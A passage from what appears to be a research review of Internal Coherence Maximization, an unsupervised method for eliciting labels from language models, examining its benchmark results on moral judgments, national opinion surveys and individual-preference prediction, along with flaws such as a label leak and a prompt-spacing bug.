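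Such disputes are harder to settle because ICM takes so much compute. Each step computes mutual predictability at least once, which requires a forward pass (one run of the model) for every example labelled so far. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 passes, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples and 500,000 for 1,000. The prompts also grow longer. With Llama 70B on four high-end graphics processors, ICM took Shrivastava and colleagues hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping with up to 128 examples per prompt labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Checking whether ten runs of ICM agree would take ten times the compute of a single run.

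### A stray space and a possible leak

The prompts in the original code ended with a space, which may have lowered accuracy. Llama's tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model reads, usually attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so a separate space is unusual before a word but normal before a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model might continue with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with randomly labelled examples more.

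The flaw could have lowered ICM's results as well as the baselines. Shrivastava and colleagues could not get ICM to run reliably, so they compared their own methods, run with the corrected prompt, against Wen and colleagues' published figures. The comparison may therefore be unfair to ICM.

Wen and colleagues also cite low zero-shot accuracy as one of several reasons to doubt that Llama had seen the benchmark answers during pretraining. But on Alpaca, adding one example with a meaningless label to the prompt raised accuracy almost to the level reached with correct labels. The model must already have had the relevant ability, which the zero-shot prompt failed to elicit. Near-chance zero-shot accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a task is unfamiliar to the model.

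TruthfulQA has a different problem, which concerns its consistency rule. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in practice used the reference labels, so two answers had to receive the same label if their reference labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the listed answers include London, Rome and Moscow, all with the same reference label. The algorithm has to mark them all true or all false, so recognising one obvious error is enough to label the others correctly.

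Such a leak can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a question has five answers, and the model judges each one correctly with 70% probability, independently of the others. An algorithm with access to the answer groupings can decide the whole set by majority, and will be right 84% of the time. Rerunning the experiment from a file without labels, as Wen and colleagues did, would not remove this advantage if the groupings stayed in the file.

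In the ICM paper's ablation, removing the consistency rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, even though the groupings should no longer constrain the labels without it. Most of the improvement over zero-shot prompting therefore probably does not come from the leak. The leak might account for the last few points, which bring ICM within 1.1 points of reference labels.

### Recognising a task and learning one

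*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) experimentally separates two ways labelled examples can help a model. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a task it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model works out a new relation between inputs and labels. Random labels allow only recognition, because they contain no relation to learn. To isolate learning, the researchers replaced the label names with abstract symbols that followed the correct pattern, so that the model could not identify the task from the names.

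Learning improved with larger models and more examples, but recognition did not. With the largest model and more than 16 examples, the abstract labels gave better results than random ones. So base models can learn a relation they don't already associate with the label names, if the labels follow it.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* provides a clearer case, using an author-identification task that could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The model had to identify who wrote a message. Llama 2 models learned to do this from correctly labelled examples, and their accuracy rose with more examples. They could not have learned which author was which if the labels had been random.

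By this distinction, Alpaca mostly tests recognition. The model can already recognize a helpful reply, and one example of the format is nearly enough to get it to do so. Correct labels add more on GSM8K, but random labels still produce over half of the improvement there. Success on these benchmarks is good evidence that unsupervised methods can elicit a familiar concept, but weak evidence about concepts that the model would have to learn from the labels.

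The benchmark result most relevant to poorly represented concepts is a comparison between two model sizes. On TruthfulQA, ICM did about as well as reference labels with Llama 70B but moderately worse with Llama 8B. The smaller model presumably knows less about the misconceptions in the dataset, which may explain the larger gap. But the models also differ in how well they learn from examples, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

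A simplified calculation illustrates why a method that generates its own labels works poorly on an unfamiliar task. Suppose the model's predictions keep 40% of its example labels' advantage over chance. If six of eight random starting labels are right, the examples are 75% accurate, and accuracy falls to 60%, 54% and then 52% over the next three rounds. On GSM8K, by contrast, even random labels give 61%, because the model's own knowledge raises accuracy in every round. If a model amplified the difference from chance instead of shrinking it, a start with six correct labels would lead to accurate labels, but a start with only two correct would lead to the reverse of the intended concept.

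## Comparisons with moral judgments and opinion surveys

To score ICM on moral and political questions, researchers must first decide whose answers count as correct. Alizadeh and colleagues used moral judgments that most people share. Mahbub and colleagues named a country, party or type of user in the prompt. For the opinion surveys, they counted the named group's most common answer as correct.

### Everyday moral judgments

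Alizadeh and colleagues took their judgments from two collections. The Commonsense Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, has more than 130,000 short scenarios based on different moral ideas. The model judges whether an action was clearly wrong in the commonsense task, whether an excuse is reasonable in the deontology task, whether someone deserves a certain treatment in the justice task, and which of two situations is more pleasant in the utilitarian task. Alizadeh and colleagues did not use a fifth task, on virtues.

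Because ICM takes a lot of compute, the researchers used samples of about 2,000 Norm Bank claims and 1,000 scenarios for each ETHICS task. On the Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four base models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. With a bare prompt, Llama 8B did little better than chance and Llama 70B reached about 75%. Results on ETHICS varied more by task.

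| Task and model | Base model, zero-shot | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense, Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice, Llama 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Deontology and justice, Llama 70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarian, Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian, Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian, Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on ICM's labels raised accuracy slightly further, to about the level of fine-tuning on human labels. The comparison may not be like for like, because Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, while ICM's labels were used to fine-tune base models. The Norm Bank also includes commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, so good results on both collections are not fully independent.

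A third test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 descriptions of people to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Alizadeh and colleagues counted an error when a model did not affirm a right. Base models made errors on 12% of statements, chat models on 10% and ICM on 4%. The design favours ICM because the expected answer is the same for every group, so the model can repeat the label that the prompt shows for other groups. A fairer test would include rights that differ between groups, such as the right of foreign residents to vote in national elections.

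### Why the utilitarian task went badly

The utilitarian labels don't require weighing trade-offs or adding up consequences for several people, though Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to rank situations by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the viewpoint of a typical American. One of their examples ranks biting into a sour apple above biting into a capsule of laundry detergent. In 2020, a simple program that averaged word meanings and ignored word order got 67.9% of such comparisons right after training on the labels. ICM's 60% with two of the models is low for such a task, even though ICM had no labels to learn from.

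The cause may be the prompt, which first asks "Which statement is more useful?" and then presents the claim that one statement is "more pleasant" than the other. In Alizadeh and colleagues' example, someone plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who giggles all afternoon in one version and gets tired enough to nap without whining in the other. The first version sounds more pleasant, but the second is arguably more useful. A model that answers the question about usefulness will therefore often disagree with the reference label.

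If that is the cause, a confusing task description explains the utilitarian result, and replacing one word should raise the scores. Llama 70B's much higher zero-shot accuracy doesn't show whether the wording is the cause, since a larger model might be better at predicting what people enjoy or less affected by the contradictory wording.

### Scenarios chosen for agreement

ETHICS leaves out moral disputes by design. Hendrycks and colleagues had several workers relabel the scenarios and discarded any scenario with low agreement. They took the longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on who was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also told workers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain.

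A high score on ETHICS therefore means that ICM's labels agree with a consensus among people like these. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels, slightly less than the 96% that ICM reached with Mistral on its sample. Some of the annotators' disagreements probably reflect different norms, which this scoring counts as mistakes, so the gap is not good evidence that Mistral has better moral judgment.

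Agreement also makes the task easier for ICM. If nearly everyone who writes about feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog condemns it, a base model's training text contains that answer many times. The Reddit scenarios may be easier still, because the training text could include the original threads and their verdicts.

Two other studies, neither of which used ICM, suggest that models predict majority judgments less well when people agree less. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models with ten annotators per scenario. When eight or nine annotators agreed, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did only slightly better than chance. The largest models matched the annotators at rates in the low to mid 80s (percent) when agreement fell below 90%. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examines choices between patients who need a transplant. Models often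 matched the majority in clear cases but diverged sharply when the trade-off was contested. They also tended to give a single firm recommendation where people remained divided.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 contentious scenarios, which they kept separate from the main dataset. Models from 2020 were poor at telling these from the clear-cut ones, with AUROCs between 56% and 69%. Running ICM on both sets would show whether its labels become less predictable from one another when people disagree, or remain predictable because ICM finds some other pattern.

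An anecdote from the online discussion of ICM points to the second possibility. A commenter ran the method on a set of everyday moral dilemmas and periodically asked the model to explain its labels. By about the middle of the run, the explanations had settled on a contrast between restraint, self-care and keeping to principles on one side, and assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end on the other. Neither side is the morally right one. The report was informal and gave no accuracy figures, and a model's explanation of its labels may not describe what produced them. But a search for a consistent pattern could plausibly end this way when there is no consensus to find.

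### The same verdict for different reasons

A model and a majority may agree without applying the same concept. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had three human annotators and several chat models judge each of 500 selected ETHICS scenarios. For the commonsense, deontology and justice scenarios, the annotators and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. The best models matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89% of scenarios, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

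The annotators and models agreed less on the reasons. In one scenario, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and another person replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the deontology scenarios, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, in 38% of cases, while the three leading commercial models chose "morally wrong" in 57%.

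Some of this difference is ordinary variation between people. When two annotators listed the moral principles behind a deontology judgment, the overlap between their lists averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap between an annotator and a model was only slightly lower, at 0.24. The reasons a model states also may not be the ones that led to its verdict.

The finding still matters for ICM because its labels could follow the wrongness of a situation instead of the relevance of the excuse. In the toll-booth case, a model using either concept would reject the excuse. The labels would differ for a bad excuse that involves no wrongdoing, such as refusing to walk the dog today because it had a walk yesterday. ICM's accuracy on such cases would show which concept its labels follow, which can't be determined from its average accuracy on the deontology task.

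### Predicting a group's answers

Mahbub and colleagues asked what particular groups think instead of what is right. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a persona, such as the population of Brazil, and collect questions with possible answers.
2. Use ICM with a base model to label claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'".
3. Put the labelled claims into a prompt for the chat version of the same model, and ask it about questions that were not among the examples.

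The labels come from a base model because there is evidence that chat training narrows the range of views a model expresses. The chat version then makes the predictions because it follows instructions better.

The figures below are for Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns differ only in where the example labels came from.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | With ICM's labels | With reference labels |
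|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | The most common survey answer in each of 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | The most common answer among US Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Which of two replies suits a user who wants a given style | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | A written answer that represents a US political group, scored from 0 to 5 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

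Without any examples, the chat model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA, so ICM's labels clearly helped. The OvertonBench scores come from another language model. Its ratings correlate well with human ratings (0.88), but it may share some stereotypes with the model it is judging.

In these experiments, matching the accuracy achieved with reference labels is less demanding than it sounds. Even with all examples labeled correctly, accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA reached only about 71%, presumably because knowing what Brazilians think about one question is often little help in predicting what they think about the next. ICM's own labels for the 13 countries averaged 81% accuracy, well above the chat model's predictions from those labels, so someone with a fixed list of questions might do better to run ICM on those questions directly. But the two figures come from different models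 and procedures, so the difference may have several causes.

Correct labels also seem to matter more on GlobalOpinionQA than on Alpaca. A condition that apparently used random labels scored 61.4%, slightly worse than no examples. Showing the answer format was not enough, so the model must have learned something about the countries from the labels.

### Labels that are equally accurate but less coherent

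Mahbub and colleagues tested whether coherence helps apart from accuracy by randomly altering ICM's labels while keeping their accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. Suppose ICM labels 80 of 100 questions correctly. Correcting ten of its mistakes and adding ten new ones leaves the accuracy at 80%, but the new mistakes fit the other labels less well. The altered labels gave worse results in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exception involved a small model that did little better than chance under any condition.

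The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size on GlobalOpinionQA is unclear. Mahbub and colleagues write that ICM's labels scored about eight points higher than the altered ones, and that the altered ones fell to the zero-shot level. But in their detailed results, the altered labels scored 67.0%, which is 4.7 points below ICM and 3.1 points above zero-shot. By those figures, the altered labels kept about 40% of ICM's improvement over zero-shot.

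As in the similar test by Wen and colleagues, the alterations probably moved some mistakes from difficult questions to easy ones, so they changed more than coherence. Another country's real answers would make a better comparison. If the most common answers in France and Germany agree on 80% of questions, the German answers are 80% accurate as labels for France, and they are coherent because they describe a real population. If they help less than ICM's French labels, coherence can't be the whole explanation.

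Mahbub and colleagues connect their result with reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two are consistent. On their account, this consistency makes a set of values valid. But in reflective equilibrium, the people who hold the values make the adjustments and can reject the result. ICM changes a label for Nigeria when it doesn't fit the other labels, without any Nigerians reconsidering their views.

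Their own data show that consistent answers can be inaccurate. Without examples, the base model gave highly consistent answers on GlobalOpinionQA, seldom accepting or rejecting both of two opposite options, but its accuracy was only 54%.

### Which groups gained, and why

The results behind these averages varied widely. With ICM's labels, accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. Among the American groups, it rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents. ICM's labels for Independents were 76% accurate, compared with about 90% for the two parties. Independents have no party line for a model to learn, and many lean towards one party or the other, so one Independent's answers are a poor guide to another's.

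The benefit of ICM's labels also depended on the model. On GlobalOpinionQA, they improved predictions as much as reference labels did for only the largest of the six models. For most of the others, they gave half to two-thirds of the improvement that reference labels gave. With OLMo-3-7B, a small model, predictions were worse with ICM's labels than with no examples on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum of knowledge about a group's values before there is anything to elicit.

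They attribute the differences between countries to sparse training text, but this seems unlikely to be the main cause. They list Britain, Nigeria and Indonesia as the three countries where ICM is least accurate, yet English text probably covers few countries better than Britain. They also report in their appendix that gains on GlobalOpinionQA were largest for personas with weak baseline accuracy. If a weak baseline indicated sparse text, those personas should have gained least.

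The bare prompt may have failed to elicit information the model had about Turkey and Jordan, whereas the model may have had little information about Nigeria. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to show this.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) provides better evidence that coverage matters. Models' predictions were more accurate for countries with higher internet use, but the relationship was weak, explaining between 8% and 24% of the variation in error, depending on the model. Internet use is also only an indirect measure of how much text a country contributes. Researchers could check coverage directly with the OLMo models, whose developer publishes the training data, by counting how much of that text concerns each country and comparing the totals with ICM's gains.

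### Asking people about the least certain questions

For the three weakest countries, Mahbub and colleagues tried adding a few correct answers. After ICM had labeled all the questions, they picked the one whose label was hardest to predict from the rest, fixed its label to the correct answer so that the search couldn't change it, and ran ICM again. They divided the questions into four groups and fixed one answer in each, so every country received four. For comparison, they also tried fixing answers to random questions, and to the questions on which the chat model was least confident (active learning).

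| Accuracy on new questions | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions ICM was least certain about | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Questions the chat model was least certain about | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Random questions | 61% | 54% | 42% |

The Nigerian result was 28 points better when the four labels went to the right questions, but much of this difference may come from the search rather than the choice of questions. In the main experiments, Mahbub and colleagues repeated each search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result, whereas here they used only one starting point.

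The coherence scores suggest that some of these single searches went badly. For Nigeria, the run with targeted questions ended with a score of 142, and the run with random questions ended with 99. The second run could have reached the first run's labelling unless that labelling was wrong on any of the four randomly chosen questions. Since 92% of the first run's labels were correct, the chance that all four were right is about 72%. The search with random questions therefore probably missed a much more coherent labelling that it could have reached.

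The results show other signs of instability. In the run with random questions, 79% of Nigeria's example labels were correct, but the model that learned from them got only 42% of the new questions right, which is below the 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false claims. The starting accuracy is also uncertain. Mahbub and colleagues describe a jump of more than thirty points from a roughly even baseline, but a rise from about 50% to 70% is only twenty points. A 50% baseline would also mean that adding correct answers to random questions made the predictions worse.

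The differences for Indonesia are small. GlobalOpinionQA has 180 questions, or about 45 in each group, so the seven-point advantage of targeted questions is about 13 questions overall. Labels for Indonesia were also more accurate with random questions (81%) than with targeted ones (75%), although the paper says targeting did best on this measure.

The paper is also unclear about how the three countries were chosen. The main text says that they had the lowest accuracy, but the appendix says that they had statistically significant differences. ICM's labels for Britain and Indonesia were more accurate than those for Pakistan or Brazil, so label accuracy was not the criterion. If the researchers chose countries after seeing where the method worked, the table exaggerates its usual benefit. Three significant results among thirteen countries would still be more than chance normally produces. Repeating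 the experiment for all thirteen, from perhaps twenty starting points each, would give a much better estimate of that benefit.

Four labels may also take more work to collect than it seems, because each was the most common answer in a national survey sample. Asking one Nigerian would not be enough. On a question that divides the country 55 to 45, that person would have a 45% chance of giving the less common answer. These may be the questions that ICM selects, since a label can be hard to predict either because the model has little information about Nigeria or because Nigerians are almost evenly split. In the second case, the correct label is of little help in predicting their answers to other questions.

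### What the most common answer hides

A prediction about a country counts as correct if it matches the answer that most respondents chose, whether 51% or 95% of them chose it. ICM's confidence doesn't show the size of the majority either. A label probability of 0.95 means high confidence about which answer is most common, but that answer could still have only a slight lead.

On questions with three options, the most common answer may not have a majority. If the responses split 40, 35 and 25%, the reference label for the first option is "True", but the claim in the prompt reads "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as" followed by that option. Taken literally, this claim is false for all three options, so a model that knew the exact percentages could be marked wrong for labelling the first one "False".

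Answers that are each the most common can also form a combination that nobody holds. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most common answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two-thirds of the population answer yes to each question, but no one answers yes to all three. A method that perfectly reproduced one citizen's views would therefore get only two of the three labels right. This matters for ICM because Mahbub and colleagues justify it by saying that a position on one issue constrains positions on related issues, which holds for individuals but not necessarily for a list of national majorities. As in the example of burgers and fries, coherence could then favour a typical person's answers over the ones scored as correct.

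Scoring against the whole distribution of answers would avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) does this by comparing models' answers with the proportion of people who gave each response in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Mahbub and colleagues also say that they compare predicted and observed distributions, but the figure they cite for this shows only accuracy. If 55% of a group favours a policy, a model that predicts 55% and one that predicts 100% get the same accuracy score, even though the second overstates support by 45 points and would lead readers to think the group was unanimous.

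### What the persona's name adds

The country results are consistent with the failure on poems about the sun, where the prompt left out whose taste set the labels. A prompt about Brazil identifies whose answers count, so the labels for Brazil can differ from those for Japan. A base model's training data may also include news reports, surveys and arguments that help it predict what Brazilians would answer.

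It is less certain how much the model uses this information, because countries often agree. One GlobalOpinionQA question asks whether women should have equal rights with men, and "Should" is probably the most common answer nearly everywhere. A model could get many such questions right while ignoring the country's name. The study has no condition that measures how well the model would do by giving every country the same answers.

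Researchers could measure the effect of naming the country in the prompt by asking ICM to label the Nigerian questions as if they were about Britain, then comparing both sets of labels with the Nigerian survey. If the British labels fit about as well, the model has learned little about what distinguishes Nigeria, and naming the country can't make up for that. The comparison should focus on questions where the two countries' most common answers differ, since only those can show whether the name made a difference.

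Two Brazilians who disagree with each other still get the same labels, as the sun lover and the sun hater did.

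## Personalization studies: the preferences of one individual

No published study appears to have tested ICM on the preferences of real individuals. Mahbub and colleagues came closest in their work on chatbot replies, but they used keywords to sort the dataset's personas into four general types, so their results concern shared styles rather than one person's preferences.

Researchers have used other methods to predict one person's judgments from a description of the person, a few of their choices, or a short interview. ICM in its basic form uses no such information, so the results of these methods suggest how much information about the individual helps prediction.

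### Predicting from a description

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, described a real person to a language model and asked which of two responses that person would prefer. The descriptions covered details such as age, country, politics and personality. GPT-4, the best of the four models, was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. That average includes a score of 94.6% on a dataset in which one of the two responses practically repeats the description. On the other three datasets, GPT-4 scored 73% for chatbot replies, 64% for survey answers and 59% for reactions to upsetting news articles.

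Even these figures overstate what the descriptions contributed. The researchers repeated two of the tests using only the least important feature of each description. According to totals calculated from their reported counts, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63% to 59% on survey answers but stayed at 73% on chatbot replies. The description of the person made no measurable difference on the chatbot replies, where GPT-4 was presumably choosing the reply that most people would like, as ICM does on Alpaca.

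The descriptions may contain too little information for even a better model to predict much more accurately. When three crowd workers read them and voted on 300 of the survey questions, they were right 63% of the time, about the same as GPT-4. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink.

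GPT-4's stated certainty partly indicated when a description had too little detail. It was right on 80% of the survey questions where it gave a certainty of at least 80 out of 100, but these were only 16% of all the questions.

### Predicting from a few choices

Literary taste is the closest real counterpart to the poems about the sun. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each read 100 pairs of short passages and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The passages came from old and recent fiction, online stories, poetry and AI-written text. The readers agreed with each other very little.

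The researchers then fine-tuned a separate small language model for each reader. When trained on 90 of a reader's choices, the model predicted 75.8% of the others correctly. When trained on only 15, it still predicted about 70% correctly. A model can therefore learn at least part of an individual's taste in writing, and 15 choices are enough to reach most of the accuracy achieved with 90.

Predicting the majority's choice was harder. The same kind of model reached 67.7%, no better than a chatbot that had seen none of the data. This may be because individuals are more consistent than groups, whose most common answers can form a combination that nobody holds. A simpler explanation is that too few readers judged each pair. Sixty readers each judged 100 of about 2,000 pairs, which gives roughly three readers per pair, so replacing one reader could often have changed the majority.

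The readers also answered 34 survey questions about their reading habits and tastes. These answers contained some relevant information, but adding them to a reader's choices did not reliably improve the predictions. Describing a taste in the prompt may therefore improve predictions less for real readers than it would for the sun lover, whose rule fits in one sentence.

Tastes have some structure that a method could exploit. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each reader in several creative-writing datasets and grouped the readers by which textual features mattered to them. General readers mostly fell into one group, and literary critics and other experts into the other. But the two kinds of reader mostly came from different datasets, so differences between the texts may explain part of this split.

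### What unlabelled examples add

*PerSPL* provides the best evidence on whether a model can extend a few personal labels by labelling further examples itself. It includes two tests with real people, one using preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and the other using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbot replies. The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the original training group. The personalized methods received 50 labelled comparisons from each new person in the Reddit test and 12 from each new person in the Chatbot Arena test.

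| Method | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, with no data from these users | 64.6% | 76.9% |
| One shared model trained on the users' pooled labels | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| *PerSPL* | 70.1% | 81.0% |

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) introduced meta reward modelling, which learns a starting point that a few labels can adapt to a new person. This method and *PerSPL* each beat the shared model by over five points on the Reddit summaries. On Chatbot Arena, general ideas of a good reply account for most of the accuracy, and the personal labels add a few points at best.

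Very little of this improvement comes from the unlabelled examples. *PerSPL* predicts whether a given user would have liked or rejected each reply in a shared pool, keeps the confident predictions as labels, and trains on them. In its simplest form, this lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for people in the training group, because comparisons only teach a model how two replies to the same prompt differ. For example, a model could score the preferred and rejected replies 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both rankings are right, but the rejected reply scored 100 looks far better than the preferred reply scored 1. Replies in the pool aren't paired with another reply to the same prompt, so their scores have to be compared with those of replies to other prompts, and many of the resulting labels will be wrong.

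*PerSPL* corrects this by pushing the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. With the correction, training on the model's own labels raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for people in the training group but by only 0 to 0.6 points for new people, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the labelled comparisons.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a simple test of whether a personalized model is really personal, which gives each user the settings that a method has fitted to somebody else. On its data, the swap changed the quality of the selected texts by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including the paper's own, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with a reference text. These methods had therefore learned little about individual users.

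People may also differ less than some figures suggest. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked chatbots separately for each user and compared the results with the overall ranking. The average correlation was only 0.04 with one standard rating method, which would make the overall ranking almost useless for predicting an individual's preferences, but 0.43 with another. The size of this gap suggests that many users had cast too few votes for a reliable personal ranking. The existing reward model in the table picked the Chatbot Arena users' preferred reply more than three-quarters of the time without any information about them.

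*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also calls its method ICM, but here the name means Intrinsic Curiosity Modeling, which trains on labels and is unrelated to Internal Coherence Maximization. The study predicted how individual experts had judged 48 stories on five aspects of creativity, with three experts per story. Its best model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts', compared with 0.24 for GPT-5, which saw one example of the expert's judgment. However, the method uses a score that measures how much an expert's written explanation changes the model's opinion of a story, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the model still receives the explanation when it is tested. If it does, the result is weak evidence that the method can predict taste, because an explanation usually reveals the verdict.

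### How many comparisons identify a taste

In principle, very few labels can identify a person's taste. Suppose a model can represent 1,024 features of a poem, and a person's taste consists of liking or disliking exactly one of them. There are then 2,048 (2¹¹) possible tastes. If each pair of poems is chosen so that half of the remaining tastes imply a preference for poem A and half for poem B, each answer rules out half of them, and 11 answers leave only one.

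Real people make mistakes. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries less information:

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

Since 11/0.53 is about 20.7, the person needs to answer at least roughly 21 questions, and that few could work only if the pairs are chosen well. With randomly chosen pairs, a particular wrong taste has at most a 0.8ⁿ chance of fitting n answers at least as well as the right one. Multiplying by the 2,047 wrong tastes shows that 48 answers are enough to find the right one at least 95% of the time.

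The procedure works only if the person's taste is on the list. If it isn't, the procedure still ends after 11 answers with one taste remaining, because every answer rules out half of them whatever the person says. That taste will match all 11 answers, but if it is unrelated to what the person likes, it will be right only half the time on new pairs. The list reduced the number of answers needed by letting each answer count as evidence about every other poem. Without a suitable feature to connect the poems, an answer about one pair is no evidence about the next, so a person with 1,000 pairs might have to judge them all.

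A few more randomly chosen pairs would usually expose an unrelated feature, as in the earlier check against trusted labels. A taste that the model can represent only approximately is harder to notice. If the nearest feature on the list agrees with the person 90% of the time, the disagreements look like 10% random error. Asking the person the same questions again would help distinguish the two, since people are unlikely to repeat the same random mistakes.

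Some of *PerSPL*'s simulated users show that how well a model represents a concept can matter more than the number of labels. Most of these users care almost entirely about one of five qualities of a reply, such as correctness or verbosity, as rated by human annotators. Three good comparisons could be enough to identify that quality. Yet accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0% when new users supplied 50 comparisons instead of 10. The model probably learned early which quality each user cared about but could not reliably identify which reply had more of it. Noise in the annotators' ratings may also have limited accuracy.

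### Asking the person

A model can also ask questions that cover many cases at once. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). Each of the 388 participants gave their views on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

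GPT-4 questioned some participants by making up specific cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions about their general preferences, or asking open questions. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. When the preferences were about articles, some participants instead labelled examples from an existing collection.

On average, all three kinds of question led to better predictions than no information about the person, though for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only for the invented cases. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on every subject, but the study had too few participants to confirm the difference on the ethics of stealing bread. Most people found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

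Questions help because people rarely think of everything that matters. A follow-up question can settle whether someone who says they like articles about tennis wants to follow professional matches or improve their own serve. For email addresses, the written paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A model that followed the written rule would have mislabeled that address, and so would ICM if its task description included the rule.

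The participants' answers also differed enough to make the questions worthwhile. The average entropy of the test questions was 0.77 bits, so someone who always guessed the most common answer could be right at most 77% of the time. Simulating participants with GPT-4 worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgments.

### When the same person answers differently

Searching for consistent labels relies on the person's preferences being consistent. People often contradict themselves, which limits how well any method can predict their preferences.

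In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions and repeated 88 of them two to four weeks later. The two sets of answers matched 81.7% of the time, with partial credit for numbers that were close together. The researchers use this figure as a benchmark for models that simulate individual people. They also cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, whose simulations drew on long interviews and predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people repeated them. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, such simulations would predict about 68% of answers correctly.

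A model can in principle predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone has a settled view on each yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time by mistake. Two of their answers to the same question will agree if both match the settled view or both are mistakes, which happens 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A model that always predicted the settled view would match any one answer 90% of the time. This kind of inconsistency doesn't prevent a search for coherence from working, and the search might even correct the person's mistakes.

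Other kinds of inconsistency are more troublesome. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

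On average, participants departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of cases, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when several considerations favoured each patient. These figures probably understate the inconsistency, because the "usual" choice is whichever one the person made more often. Someone who answered the same comparison six times by flipping a coin would, on average, appear 66% consistent.

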